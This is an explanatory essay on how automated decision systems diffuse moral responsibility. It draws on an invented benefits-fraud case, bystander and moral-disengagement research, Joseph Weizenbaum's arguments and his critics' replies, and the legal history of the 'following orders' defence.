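# Diffusion of responsibility in automated decision systems: the "I was only following the system" defence and Weizenbaum's warnings

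## What does it mean to say that an automated system diffuses responsibility?

An automated decision system is software that makes, scores or recommends decisions about people or actions, whether or not a person approves them. Public bodies use such systems to rule on loans, benefits and tax returns, and some American judges consult them on sentencing and parole. An old complaint about these systems is that they diffuse responsibility, meaning that when a decision turns out to be wrong, everyone involved can say, often truthfully, that they did not make it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made this complaint in the 1970s about programs that were too large and too often patched for anyone to understand.

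An invented case illustrates the complaint. A ministry that pays benefits to people on low wages uses a private vendor's program to compare claimants' files with tax records and flag likely fraud. The program flags a woman who has declared all her earnings, because it has matched her file to the wages of someone else with the same name and date of birth. A clerk sends the standard letter, which stops her payments and demands money back. The clerk's manager has set a target of forty letters a day. The minister bought the system two years earlier to reduce fraud. The claimant falls behind on her rent and loses her flat.

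The clerk can say that she did not produce the flag, could not see how the program had produced it, and had instructions to send a letter for every flag. Her manager never opened the file; he set a number that came from the ministry's savings plan. The vendor's programmers built the matching rule that the contract asked for, warned in the manual that it would sometimes confuse two people, and never ruled on anyone's benefit. The minister approved a purchase that her officials recommended after a successful trial, in a field where she has no expertise. None of them is lying, but the claimant has still lost her flat and cannot find anyone who decided to accuse her.

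### Four senses of "responsible"

Part of the difficulty is that "responsibility" has more than one sense. *Causal responsibility* means having helped to bring something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but it may be wrong to blame him for it. Everyone in the benefits case helped to cause the letter, and so did the program. "It wasn't me" is therefore false for each of them if it means "I had no part in it".

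The pleas are about *moral responsibility*. A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it is appropriate to praise or blame her for it. Programs cause harm, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophers deny that current computers are moral agents that can bear blame. Any blame must therefore go to people.

*Accountability* has a narrower meaning in the study of public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor need not be personally at fault. In Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, civil servants answer to their minister and the minister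 answers to parliament, so the minister in the example may have to account for a letter she never saw. A program cannot be accountable to anybody in this sense. A slide said to come from a 1979 IBM presentation states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. The slide appears in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, which gives a Twitter post as its only source.

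*Liability* is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and the law can impose it on someone who did nothing morally wrong. Bovens writes that most Western countries accept that corporate bodies can also be liable in civil, administrative and even criminal law, although most European states exempt public bodies from criminal liability. A court can therefore hold a ministry liable without first working out which official was at fault. The claimant might get her money back and hear the minister apologise in parliament without anyone having established who was to blame.

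To settle that question, philosophers usually ask whether the person had enough control over what she did and whether she knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes each condition as necessary for moral responsibility and the two together as sufficient.

On a common view, having control means being able to do otherwise. The clerk had some control because she could have put the file aside or telephoned the claimant, though either would have made things harder for her. If the software had posted the letters by itself and she had only answered the telephone, she would have had none. But responsibility may not depend only on the ability to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1969 paper that a person who acts for his own reasons can be responsible even if something would have prevented him from doing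 anything else. If the clerk thinks most claimants are cheats and is glad to send the letter, then on Frankfurt's view the fact that the software would have sent it anyway does little to excuse her.

Whether a person knew enough to be blamed is harder to settle. To be blameworthy, she may have to be aware of the nature of her act, its moral significance, its possible consequences and the alternatives to it. The clerk knew that she was sending a letter but not that the accusation in it was false, which looks like a good excuse. The strength of that excuse depends partly on how precisely she had to foresee the harm. Some philosophers require that she expected the specific kind of event that occurred, while others require only that she believed somebody might come to harm. The difference matters a good deal with software, because a person who works with an error-prone program can seldom tell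 which claimant's case it will get wrong but can easily tell that it will get some wrong.

Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse people who are at fault for being ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gym employee who throws away the instruction booklet unread, then mistakes a wall button for a light switch and starts a treadmill with a woman standing on it. A clerk who never opened the manual, in which the vendor warned about namesakes, is in much the same position, and so is a minister who deliberately avoided asking. Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 for a stricter test. On his argument, we can blame the clerk for not reading the manual only if she knew at the time that it was wrong not to read it, or if her ignorance of that came from an earlier fault. Few people who skip a manual think they are doing wrong, so sincere ignorance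 would excuse far more often than most of us suppose. His opponents answer that people could then escape blame simply by not thinking about the morality of what they do. This objection seems strong for an office that works through forty letters a day, because the routine encourages people not to think.

### Sharing responsibility and handing it over

Psychologists have studied how the presence of other people affects a person's sense that it is up to her to act, which is a separate question from whether a plea is sound. Darley and Latané (1968) reported the classic experiment in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They put students at New York University, one at a time, in small rooms with headphones and a microphone, and told each that she would discuss the problems of college life over an intercom with one, two or five others. All the other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned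 early on that he was prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not tell what the others were doing. The experimenters timed how long she took to leave her room and report the seizure.

Of the 13 women who believed that only they could hear the emergency, 85% reported it before the voice cut out. So did 62% of the 26 women who believed one other person was listening, and 31% of the 13 who believed four others were. All the women who thought they were the only listener eventually went for help, but more than a third of those who thought four others were listening never did.

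Darley and Latané gave several reasons why the number of listeners should matter: the pressure to help no longer falls on one person, any blame for not helping is shared, and each listener can suppose that someone else has already gone to help. In the benefits office, the clerk likewise assumes that somebody tested the program, and the programmers assume that somebody checks the flags. Many of the students who stayed put had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. They also said that the presence of other listeners had made no difference to what they did, but the figures contradict this, so people are evidently bad at noticing when diffusion of responsibility affects them.

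A larger group can be about as likely to help the victim as a lone listener, even if each member is less likely to act. If each of *n* listeners helps independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the rates above, that comes to about 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five by the end of the fit. But help came more slowly from the larger group, and 45 seconds in, the victim had about an even chance of help from a lone listener and none from five. In a benefits office, having more people involved may not make up for each person being less likely to act even to this extent, because the formula assumes that people act independently. The clerk takes the approval of her manager and her minister as a sign that the program works, so if one of them fails to object, the others probably won't object either. The experiment also tested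 only whether a few dozen students would help in an emergency, and no machine made any decision in it.

Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, extends the idea from failures to help to acts that do harm. He uses "moral disengagement" for the ways people with ordinary moral standards keep those standards from governing a particular act. Diffusion of responsibility is one of these ways. Division of labour can produce it, because each person does a small job that seems harmless in itself and comes to think about doing it efficiently. Bandura cites a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions and said he was not the executioner. Joint decisions have a similar effect. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, people punished poor performance with what they believed were electric shocks, and they punished more harshly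 when they set the level as a group than when each person set it alone.

Displacement of responsibility is a separate mechanism, in which a person sees her act as coming from an authority and so does not regard herself as its author. Bandura's examples include Nazi camp staff who claimed that they were only carrying out orders, and subjects in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where the experimenter assured them that he took full responsibility. Such people remain careful in their work. Bandura thinks that the best functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors but no responsibility for the harm they do, which would fit a clerk who takes pride in clearing her forty letters by four o'clock. Outside the laboratory, superiors rarely accept responsibility so openly, and instead arrange not to know about the harm.

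All of these authorities are human beings. The claim that a computer can take their place needs separate evidence, though Bandura's remarks on language make it plausible. He observes that people sometimes speak of objects as agents, and quotes a driver who told the police that a telephone pole had been approaching him when it struck his car. "The system flagged you" has a similar grammar. One large difference is that a program, unlike a commander, cannot take responsibility and later stand trial for it, so a clerk who hands her responsibility to a program hands it to nobody.

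In everyday speech the two excuses are easy to tell apart. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, illustrates displacement with a company that says silly regulations forced it to hide its violations, and diffusion with an employee who says that it wasn't his idea and everyone said OK. A clerk who says "we all had a part" admits to a part but claims it was small. If she says "the computer decided", she denies having any part, so strictly speaking she cannot say both. Each excuse can also occur without the other, since five officials who vote on a case without any software can spread the blame among themselves, and a clerk working alone with a program can put all of it on the program.

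The two excuses also need different replies. If someone says she played only a small part, one can answer that her blame does not shrink because others share it. If four people could each have stopped the letter, all four failed to. If she says she was following the computer, one has to show that she had a choice. A ministry that named a single official as responsible for every letter would limit the spreading of blame without reducing that official's deference to the program.

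### Systems that decide, recommend or supply the facts

The excuses people can offer also depend on what the system does. Some systems make the decisions themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, computers in a number of countries largely issue the rulings on student loans, social benefits, speeding fines and tax returns, and the officials whom citizens meet have little power to question or change them. Discretion has moved from the officials at the counter to the managers and computer experts who turn the law into code. "I can't change it" may then be true, and a good excuse for the person at the counter. The people who wrote the rules can't use that excuse, but they can say that they never dealt with any particular claimant.

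Other systems only recommend a decision, so the user and the vendor can each blame the other. Judges in several American states consult programs that score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 a civil society organisation analysed 7,000 defendants' scores and reported that they predicted reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. The judges also did not fully understand how the program calculated the scores, partly because the method was proprietary. A judge can blame the score for a bad decision, and the vendor can reply that the judge was free to ignore it. Experiments on automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other available information shows it to be wrong) bear on how free the judge is in practice.

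Some automated systems only supply the information on which people base their decisions. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a defence system that could track and target aircraft automatically. Two other warships nearby had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they thought Aegis gave its crew information that they themselves lacked. Someone who acts on false information still has full control over what he does. His defence is that anyone would have done the same with that information, and to answer it one has to argue that he had reason to doubt the information.

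The program in the benefits office is hard to classify because the same code can recommend, decide or supply facts, depending on the office's rules. Officially it recommends, since a clerk sends the letter. But she must send one for every flag, so in practice the program decides. It has also supplied the facts for an appeals officer who later opens the file and finds another woman's wages in it.

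Such a case raises three separate questions. The first is whether people who work with the system feel less responsible and behave differently as a result. The second is whom claimants, newspapers and the public blame when the decision does harm. The third is who is in fact responsible, given what each person controlled and knew, and whether it is possible that no one is when there are so many contributors and a machine that nobody fully predicts. The answers can differ, since the clerk might feel no guilt, take most of the public's blame, and deserve rather little of it.

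## What did Weizenbaum warn about complex computer systems, and what did his critics answer?

Joseph Weizenbaum worried about programs whose rules nobody could state, unlike the program in the benefits office, which matched names and dates of birth. According to a note in the magazine Computers and People (1976), he had belonged to the General Electric team that developed the Bank of America's first computer system for deposit accounts, and had designed a programming language, SLIP. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that held conversations in the role of a psychotherapist.

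As Angus explains in *Wisdom and Machines* (1979), Weizenbaum based his modest program ELIZA on a kind of therapy in which the therapist gives little direction, so that the patient would supply the context and the program would need no knowledge of the world. Others hailed it as the beginning of electronic psychotherapy for patients who could not get a human therapist. Their reaction astounded him, and his attempt to explain it grew into *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had already published the core of his argument about responsibility in 1972.

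### A system without an author

That argument starts from a contrast between two ways of building a program. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, published in *Science*, Weizenbaum (1972) praised Dendral, which contained more chemistry than many chemists with doctorates know, and Mathlab, which was as strong in applied mathematics. Their programmers had built them on explicit theories. If a user thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer, then, unless there is a plain programming error, the user is disputing a piece of mathematics and can check it.

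Governments and armies relied on a different kind of program, one not based on any theory that anyone could explain. Programmers had pieced together techniques until the programs worked, and improved them by adding what researchers learned from programs like Dendral. Weizenbaum was thinking of the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's computer war games.

Weizenbaum argued that teams of programmers build such systems over many years, and that most of the original programmers have left or turned to other work by the time anyone uses them. An organisation therefore begins to depend on a system at about the time when no single person or small team can still understand it. This can happen even if no programmer was careless and each understood her own part perfectly well.

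Weizenbaum credited Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), with foreseeing this in a 1960 article. Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but this could take them longer than the machine needed to finish its task, and their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". In principle, patience would solve the problem Wiener described. Weizenbaum's claim is stronger, because the people who could have explained the system are gone and the system has grown since.

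Weizenbaum warned that organisations come to make decisions by rules and criteria that no one knows explicitly. Nobody can safely alter those rules, because a substantial change to a system that one does not understand will very probably break it. His example was the operating systems of certain large computers. Nobody liked them, but nobody could change them much or get rid of them, because too many people had come to depend on them. An awkward operating system is only a nuisance, but he thought the same dependence was more serious when the system helped people to make policy.

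Weizenbaum wrote that a bomber pilot works at an enormous psychological distance from his victims and never sees the children he burns. He thought computer models had an even more insidious effect on policy makers, who had handed their decisions to a technology they did not understand while believing that they still made those decisions themselves. He wrote that responsibility "has altogether evaporated" and that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says".

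Weizenbaum explained what people had lost by recalling that his father used to invoke the highest authority with the words "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine a human author, work out that author's values, and agree or disagree. The Pentagon's systems had no author in this sense, so he saw no basis for anyone to challenge them.

This last step is the weakest, because a person can often show that an answer is wrong without knowing how a program reached it. The woman in the benefits case can do so with her payslips, if an official is willing to believe them. The military examples are harder to check. No document shows that a simulated war came out wrong, and a mistake in a list of targets may be discovered only after the bombing, if at all. The argument is therefore strongest where the answer cannot be checked independently, and rather weaker for tax returns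 and speeding fines.

Weizenbaum also offered little evidence. He described no particular decision, in Vietnam or at the Pentagon, that an incomprehensible program had produced. The only dated accident in the article happened on 11 September 1971, when a programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once. He used it to show how far a computer can multiply a small mistake, and added that a similar error in a military command system could launch nuclear missiles. But somebody had evidently traced the fault, so the accident is not an example of a system that nobody understood. The article is best read as plausible reasoning by someone who knew how programmers worked. Later cases would have to show whether officials defer to systems in the way he described.

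### Had responsibility really evaporated?

Later in the same article, Weizenbaum wrote that the computer scientist, "like everyone else, is responsible for his actions and their consequences". He argued that computer scientists should be modest in their claims, since the public has little to go on except what the profession and the press tell it, and that they should make the limits of their systems "brilliantly clear". They should also be ready to turn down work, such as work on speech recognition, which he expected organisations might use mainly to spy on private conversations. He argued that a scientist who answers that such systems are inevitable must either believe that society has already lost control of its technology or hold the "thoroughly immoral position that 'if I don't do it, someone else will.'"

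He gave no argument for calling that position immoral, but one is easy to make. The excuse that someone else would do the work may well be true, in which case one person's refusal would not have prevented the harm. That does not show that the person who did the work had no part in the harm. A hired killer with competitors could offer the same excuse. The excuse also holds only as long as other people are willing to do the work, and each of them can offer it too.

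Weizenbaum's view that nobody is responsible for what the system produces seems hard to reconcile with his view of individual responsibility. If every programmer and every general is responsible for what he does and for the consequences, somebody ought to be responsible for the system's output.

The sentence about the bomber pilot suggests one way to read the remark about evaporated responsibility. Weizenbaum wrote flatly that the pilot "is not responsible for burned children because he never sees their village". He plainly did not believe this, and was describing, with some bitterness, how the situation looks to the pilot. If the remark about evaporated responsibility is in the same voice, it is a psychological claim about how policy makers come to see themselves, close to what Bandura later called displacement of responsibility. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer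 Power and Human Reason*, read the book's version of the argument this way. In his summary, managers and physicians "do not feel responsible" for decisions that programs make.

But Weizenbaum went beyond feelings in the article, adding that there could now be neither right nor wrong, no question of justice, and no theory to agree or disagree with. This sounds more like a loss of accountability, since nobody can explain or justify a decision whose grounds nobody knows. A general may be badly at fault for relying on a target-selection program and still be unable to tell a committee why it picked one village over another.

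Weizenbaum wrote that the policy makers had "abdicated" their responsibility, which fits this reading because to abdicate is to give something up by one's own act. The general is then to blame for handing over the decision, even though he could not have foreseen the particular result, and the programmer is to blame for joining the project or keeping quiet about its limits. People remain responsible for building and adopting the system, although nobody can answer for any one of its outputs. On this reading the two claims are consistent, though the word "evaporated" is misleading.

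The solution works less well as a system ages. Weizenbaum expected that large systems would only grow, that past a certain point people could not abandon them, and that each generation would pass them on to the next. Human knowledge changes as it passes between generations, because people die and their successors must learn everything afresh, and he feared that computer systems would stop this renewal. An official who joins the ministry twenty years after it bought such a system did not build or choose it, cannot understand it, and has no power to switch it off, so she has abdicated nothing. If anyone was at fault, it was people who retired long ago, and they could not have known what the system would become after twenty years of patches. In her case Weizenbaum's word is close to literally true, if he was right about how hard such systems are to change or abandon.

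### What the book added

*Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* covers a much wider subject than the article. In the preface, which *Computers and People* reprinted, Weizenbaum reduced the book to two arguments, that man and machine are different and that computers ought not to be made to do certain tasks, whether or not they can do them. Chapter 9 is mainly about the difficulty of understanding large programs. The final chapter attacks what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason, the habit of treating every question as a question about means.

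One of his stories about this habit, as summarised in a University of St Andrews lecture slide on *Computer Power and Human Reason*, concerns a group of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing in Vietnam but would not oppose it on moral grounds. They proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. They took the aim of the war as given and considered only the method, which is closer to a soldier's plea that he was obeying orders than to blaming a computer. Weizenbaum evidently thought people could give up their responsibility without a computer, since he made a similar complaint about doctors, who in his view had become "mere conduits between their patients and the major drug manufacturers".

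Weizenbaum's reasons for keeping computers away from certain tasks are not entirely consistent. In a passage that Angus quotes, he wrote that since we have no way at present of making computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". On that reasoning, a wise computer could be given such tasks, so the ban would depend after all on what computers can do. Elsewhere he relied on a difference that he thought permanent. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he repeated that he could see no limit to how intelligent a computer might become, but he thought that its intelligence must always be alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs, because it learns about the world differently from a human being.

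Both reasons differ from the 1972 argument. A short program that any clerk could follow might still be unfit to decide child custody, and a vast patchwork might be harmless if it only reserved airline seats. Some accounts of the book conflate the two arguments. *What computers shouldn't do*, another University of St Andrews slide, gives incomprehensibility as the main reason for keeping law cases and battlefield planning from computers. Its example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Someone may know how the program works and still not know why it made a particular move. The example illustrates the accountability problem well, but it is not a reason to keep computers from playing chess.

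Angus admired the book but thought it left out the most important explanation. Weizenbaum traced the power of computers over people's thinking to human decisions, but he did not explain why people make those decisions. His argument about responsibility has the same gap, because he described policy makers who give up their judgement to systems they do not understand but said little about what they gain by it.

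### The critics

In 1976 several scientists wrote reviews of the book and circulated them over computer networks, and Stanford University later prepared to print three in a memo. Bruce Buchanan's review is the most useful on responsibility. He worked at Stanford and had co-written the paper on Dendral that Weizenbaum cited in 1972, so he was defending the kind of program Weizenbaum had praised.

Buchanan agreed that programs are hard to understand, which he called a great shortcoming, and that managers of many sorts had abdicated some of their responsibility to technology. But he thought programs were dangerous chiefly in the hands of poor managers. In his view, a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override it. Designers can help by building programs that show their line of reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions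 about their assumptions and methods, which makes the programs less dangerous in anyone's hands. Buchanan also cited Wiener against Weizenbaum. Wiener had recommended in a 1964 book that people give to the computer only what belongs to the computer, and Buchanan drew from this the research question of how a program can give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output.

The remedy might well work in the benefits office. If every flag came with the note "matched on name and date of birth only", the clerk would see how weak the evidence was. She could no longer say she didn't know, and the claimant would have something definite to dispute.

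The remedy works less well for the systems that worried Weizenbaum most. By Buchanan's test, nobody can competently manage a patchwork program whose programmers have left, because nobody understands the basis for its decisions. A competent manager would have to refuse to use it, which is close to what Weizenbaum wanted. It is also hard to add explanations later to a program that rests on no theory, since a list of ten thousand steps does not give the reason for a decision. Buchanan does show, however, that incomprehensibility is partly a choice. An organisation that buys a program without asking for explanations has chosen to do without them, and the person who signed the contract can fairly be blamed for that choice.

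Buchanan also objected to the principle that it is wrong to treat someone as less than a whole person. He pointed out that we sometimes want officials to treat us as anonymous, for example when we vote. The same is true in much of public administration, where a claimant may prefer a fixed rule to an official who takes an interest in her whole character. Buchanan added that, taken to extremes, Weizenbaum's position would make the worst human decision maker better qualified than the best program.

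Joshua Lederberg, the Stanford geneticist, was less troubled by programs that nobody understands. In *Weizenbaum book*, a message containing the review he had sent to the *New York Times*, Lederberg (1976) doubted whether human authors could solve some of the more complex problems by writing out every step. He wanted to let programs grow from a starting design, and he accepted that we might then be able to solve problems without understanding the solutions. He argued that we should not trust such a program just because we think we designed it cleverly, since each one is an experiment, "to be validated only by experience". Developers who train today's machine-learning systems on data, instead of writing each rule by hand, work much as he expected.

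This is a serious alternative to Weizenbaum's demand for a theory. People relied on many medicines long before anyone knew how they worked, because they could see that patients recovered. But experience can only validate a program if somebody finds out when it has gone wrong and keeps count. The benefits office would learn of its mistakes only from claimants who managed to complain, and an office that treated complaints as further evidence of fraud would never learn of them. For a system that might launch missiles, the experience would come too late. A claimant also wants to know why the program accused her, and its record of being right about most people does not explain that.

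Lederberg did not think that any of this excused people. He wrote that those who treat machines as gods deserve the human sacrifices that may follow from "neglecting the human responsibility for moral decisions". The remark is harsh and not quite accurate, since the people harmed are seldom the ones who treated the machines as gods.

Benjamin Kuipers, who worked at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, tried to restate Weizenbaum's good points in a calmer tone. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), he observed that computers are much more capable than other machines of independent and unexpected action, but held that, until we know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, "a human is responsible for any act of a machine". He thought it especially important for the general public to understand this.

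Kuipers's rule rules out the excuse that the computer decided. It does not help decide whether the clerk, her manager, the programmers or the minister is to blame, since all of them are human. It is also hard to reconcile with his observation about unexpected actions, because on most accounts a person who could not have expected a harm has some excuse for it. The rule is too strong as a statement of who is actually to blame. It makes better sense as a policy, because people who know in advance that some human will be held responsible for the machine have a reason to find out what it does before they switch it on.

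Kuipers also thought that Weizenbaum didn't need a moral argument against using computers as psychiatrists or judges, because they would be the wrong choice on technical grounds. In his view, an enormous cultural gulf would separate an intelligent computer from human beings, and social scientists can say a great deal about how much culture a judge or psychiatrist needs to share with the people before him. This technical objection would no longer hold if someone closed the gulf.

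### McCarthy and the question of when to refuse

The angriest exchange was with John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, but it had little to do with responsibility. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy found five main points in the book, none of which concerned incomprehensible programs. Much of the argument was about whether a computer should ever practise psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that a patient whose therapist was a machine would come to see himself as an object.

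His reply also shows that he objected to permanent emotional distance, not to all detachment. A surgeon needs some distance from the patient while operating, but it becomes harmful when it is permanent and he sees everyone, himself included, as something to cut and sew. This example improves on the bomber pilot of 1972 because it allows that a decent person, such as a clerk handling claims, may need to be detached to do a job well.

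McCarthy came closest to addressing the 1972 argument in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He wrote that when someone like the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, he wanted to criticise the assumptions, not rationality or logic. That seems right, and it means the fault began with a person. But a critic must be able to find the assumptions, and Weizenbaum complained that in a large enough patchwork nobody can, because they are scattered through years of work by people who have left. McCarthy noted that wrong assumptions built into a program are worse than wrong data, but he did not say how anyone would find them.

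McCarthy pressed Weizenbaum harder on the duty to refuse. Weizenbaum had called some lines of research obscene, and McCarthy asked for a definition, so that "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of it. Weizenbaum also wanted researchers to renounce projects with irreversible side effects that they could not entirely foresee. Buchanan answered that almost any interesting work on energy, transport or communication would fit that description. When Weizenbaum appealed to the inner voice that tells a scientist an act is wrong, Buchanan remarked that we cannot hear another person's conscience, so we may not feel any safer for knowing that he has consulted it.

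Weizenbaum never supplied the definition in his reply to McCarthy, because he did not believe that people need expert guidance on moral questions. His position has some merit. If the profession had an official list of forbidden projects, a scientist could claim that the list permitted everything else, and he would have one more system to follow. But the critics were right that it is hard to hold anyone to such a vague duty. Two equally conscientious researchers could disagree about speech recognition, which, as Lederberg noted, might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible but also free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words.

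The printed record contains no reply from Weizenbaum to the most important objections. In a message to Buchanan on 22 September 1976, Weizenbaum (1976) called Buchanan's review "sufficiently deep" that he would want to think hard before responding, but said he would not find the time. He also withdrew his reply to Lederberg because Lederberg had revised his review. Lederberg (1976) remarked the same day, in *Weizenbaum book reviews*, that he had changed one sentence. Only Weizenbaum's reply to McCarthy stayed in the memo.

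### Incomprehensible to whom?

Weizenbaum's student Ronni Rosenberg did more than he had done to meet Buchanan's point. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised at MIT, Rosenberg (1980) thought the existing notion of incomprehensibility was too ambitious and tried to sharpen it. Weizenbaum had written as if a system either were or were not beyond understanding. Rosenberg argued that incomprehensibility depends on the context in which people use a system and the standard by which they judge it, rather than on the system alone. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

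She used "computer system" to mean the people who design, maintain and use it as well as the machine and its programs. The kind of incomprehensibility that interested her most comes less from coding errors or obscure programming than from people's failure to see how the system relates to the problem they believe it is solving. This can happen when an organisation is keener to use a computer than to ask whether a computer suits the job. The designers then program only the parts of the problem that are easy to translate, so the system deals with some of the symptoms while its users think that it deals with the problem.

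Specialisation makes this worse. Rosenberg described programmers who do routine jobs assigned by others, in workplaces that discourage curiosity about anything beyond the immediate task. Some specialists also believe that outsiders should not question whether a computer is appropriate. Programmers therefore do not know what the system is for, and nobody else knows both its purpose and what it does.

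Rosenberg connected this with trust. People who depend on a system they cannot follow can either do the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically. In practice, she thought, they go from relying on the system to trusting it without justification. One result is that the notion of responsibility erodes. She quoted her supervisor's sentence about evaporated responsibility and asked who could answer for systems that had merely evolved into their present form. She mentioned that some people were already proposing to hold the computer itself responsible for its share of the decisions, and questioned what that could mean for the people those decisions affected.

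Her definition makes Weizenbaum's claim easier to test, because one can ask who needs to understand a given system, and for what purpose, and then check whether they do. It also narrows the claim. To take responsibility for a letter, a clerk has to understand what a flag is evidence of, but she does not have to understand the code. If she does understand the flag, the departure of the original programmers matters much less to her than Weizenbaum's account would suggest, although it still matters to whoever has to repair the program.

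Rosenberg's account also shows the limits of Buchanan's remedy. She examined technical ways of making programs easier to understand, such as formal proofs of correctness and structured programming, and concluded that for the most part they make only the program comprehensible, not the larger system around it. Suppose the benefits program gives a full and truthful explanation for every flag, such as that a claimant's declared earnings differ from the wages in the tax record with her name and date of birth. The clerk can follow each step, but the ministry bought the program to find fraud, and it finds disagreements between two sets of records. If everyone in the office treats these disagreements as fraud, they will keep accusing honest people, even if every letter includes a clear explanation.

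## Is "I was only following the system" the same defence as "I was only following orders"?

A clerk who says the system told her to send the letter sounds much like a soldier who says an officer told him to shoot. Lawyers call the soldier's plea the superior orders defence, or the Nuremberg defence, and have argued over it for more than a century. The rules are more complicated than the well-known rejection of the plea at Nuremberg suggests, and some fit the clerk much better than others.

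### How the law treats orders

At the start of the twentieth century, following orders was a valid defence. In his 1906 treatise on international law, Oppenheim wrote that an enemy could not punish soldiers for violations their commanders had ordered, because only the commanders were responsible. Charles Garraway, a former British delegate to the conference that created the International Criminal Court, recounts this history in Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024). He explains that people then regarded soldiers as tools, and that blaming one for following an order would have seemed as ridiculous as blaming a gun.

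A German court in Leipzig narrowed the "following orders" defence after the First World War. In the *Llandovery Castle* case, it tried members of a submarine crew for machine-gunning the survivors of a hospital ship. The court accepted that subordinates normally need not question an order and may assume it is lawful. It still convicted these men, because everyone, including them, knew that the law forbade killing defenceless people in lifeboats.

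The Allies went further when they set up a court to try the leading Nazis. Under Article 8 of the Charter of the International Military Tribunal, a defendant's having acted on the order of his government or a superior "shall not free him from responsibility", though the judges could give him a lighter sentence because of it. The negotiators had disagreed about this until the Soviet delegate, Iona Nikitchenko, asked whether it was proper to speak of major criminals as carrying out somebody else's order. The negotiators drafted the rule with leaders in mind, but the Allies later put a similar one into the law for trying lesser war criminals in Germany.

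The International Military Tribunal declared in its judgment that the law had never recognised orders as a defence to killing or torture in violation of the laws of war. That is hard to reconcile with Oppenheim's treatise. The Tribunal added that the true test was not the existence of the order but "whether moral choice was in fact possible". This seems to allow more of an excuse than Article 8 does, since a defendant who had no real choice might be acquitted. But his lack of choice would then excuse him, not the order, so an order he could safely have refused would not help him.

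In 1950 the International Law Commission's *Formulation of the Nurnberg Principles* turned this into a general rule. Under Principle IV, acting on orders does not relieve a person of responsibility under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The Commission left out the clause on mitigation because it thought each court should decide that question. According to the Commission's summary of its work, it made no recommendation about what to do with the principles, and the General Assembly sent them to governments for comment.

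The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, contains a more detailed rule. Under Article 33, an order from a government or a superior, military or civilian, does not relieve a person of criminal responsibility unless three conditions all hold:

- the person had a legal obligation to obey that government or superior;
- the person did not know that the order was unlawful;
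- the order was not "manifestly unlawful".

The Statute treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is available only for war crimes. Garraway doubts that any case decided under the Nuremberg wording would have been decided differently under the Statute's.

Article 31 covers coercion separately, excusing someone who acts under a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, if he acts reasonably and does not intend to cause more harm than he is trying to avoid. Dražen Erdemović, who took part in executing prisoners from Srebrenica, knew that the order was unlawful and pleaded duress before the Yugoslavia tribunal instead.

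None of these rules excuses the superior. Anyone who orders a crime is guilty of it under Article 25, and under Article 28 a military commander is also responsible if he failed to prevent crimes that he should have known his forces were committing. Oppenheim's commander is still responsible, but his subordinates can now be responsible too.

### Who compared programs with commanders?

*The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 remarks about responsibility as a warning about how difficult it is to contest a computer's decision. The remarks were not about obedience, so they are not grounds for crediting him with the comparison to "I was only following orders".

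Weizenbaum came closer to this comparison in an interview with an MIT newspaper, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985). He said that his knowledge of how German academics behaved under Hitler weighed heavily on him, and that he could not sit by while his own university behaved in the same way. He also listed excuses computer scientists gave for military work, including that tools are neutral, that nobody can know how others will use an invention, and that the research would also yield consumer goods. None of these excuses appeals to obedience. The academics he had in mind had gone along with a regime, and he did not compare a computer's output to an order.

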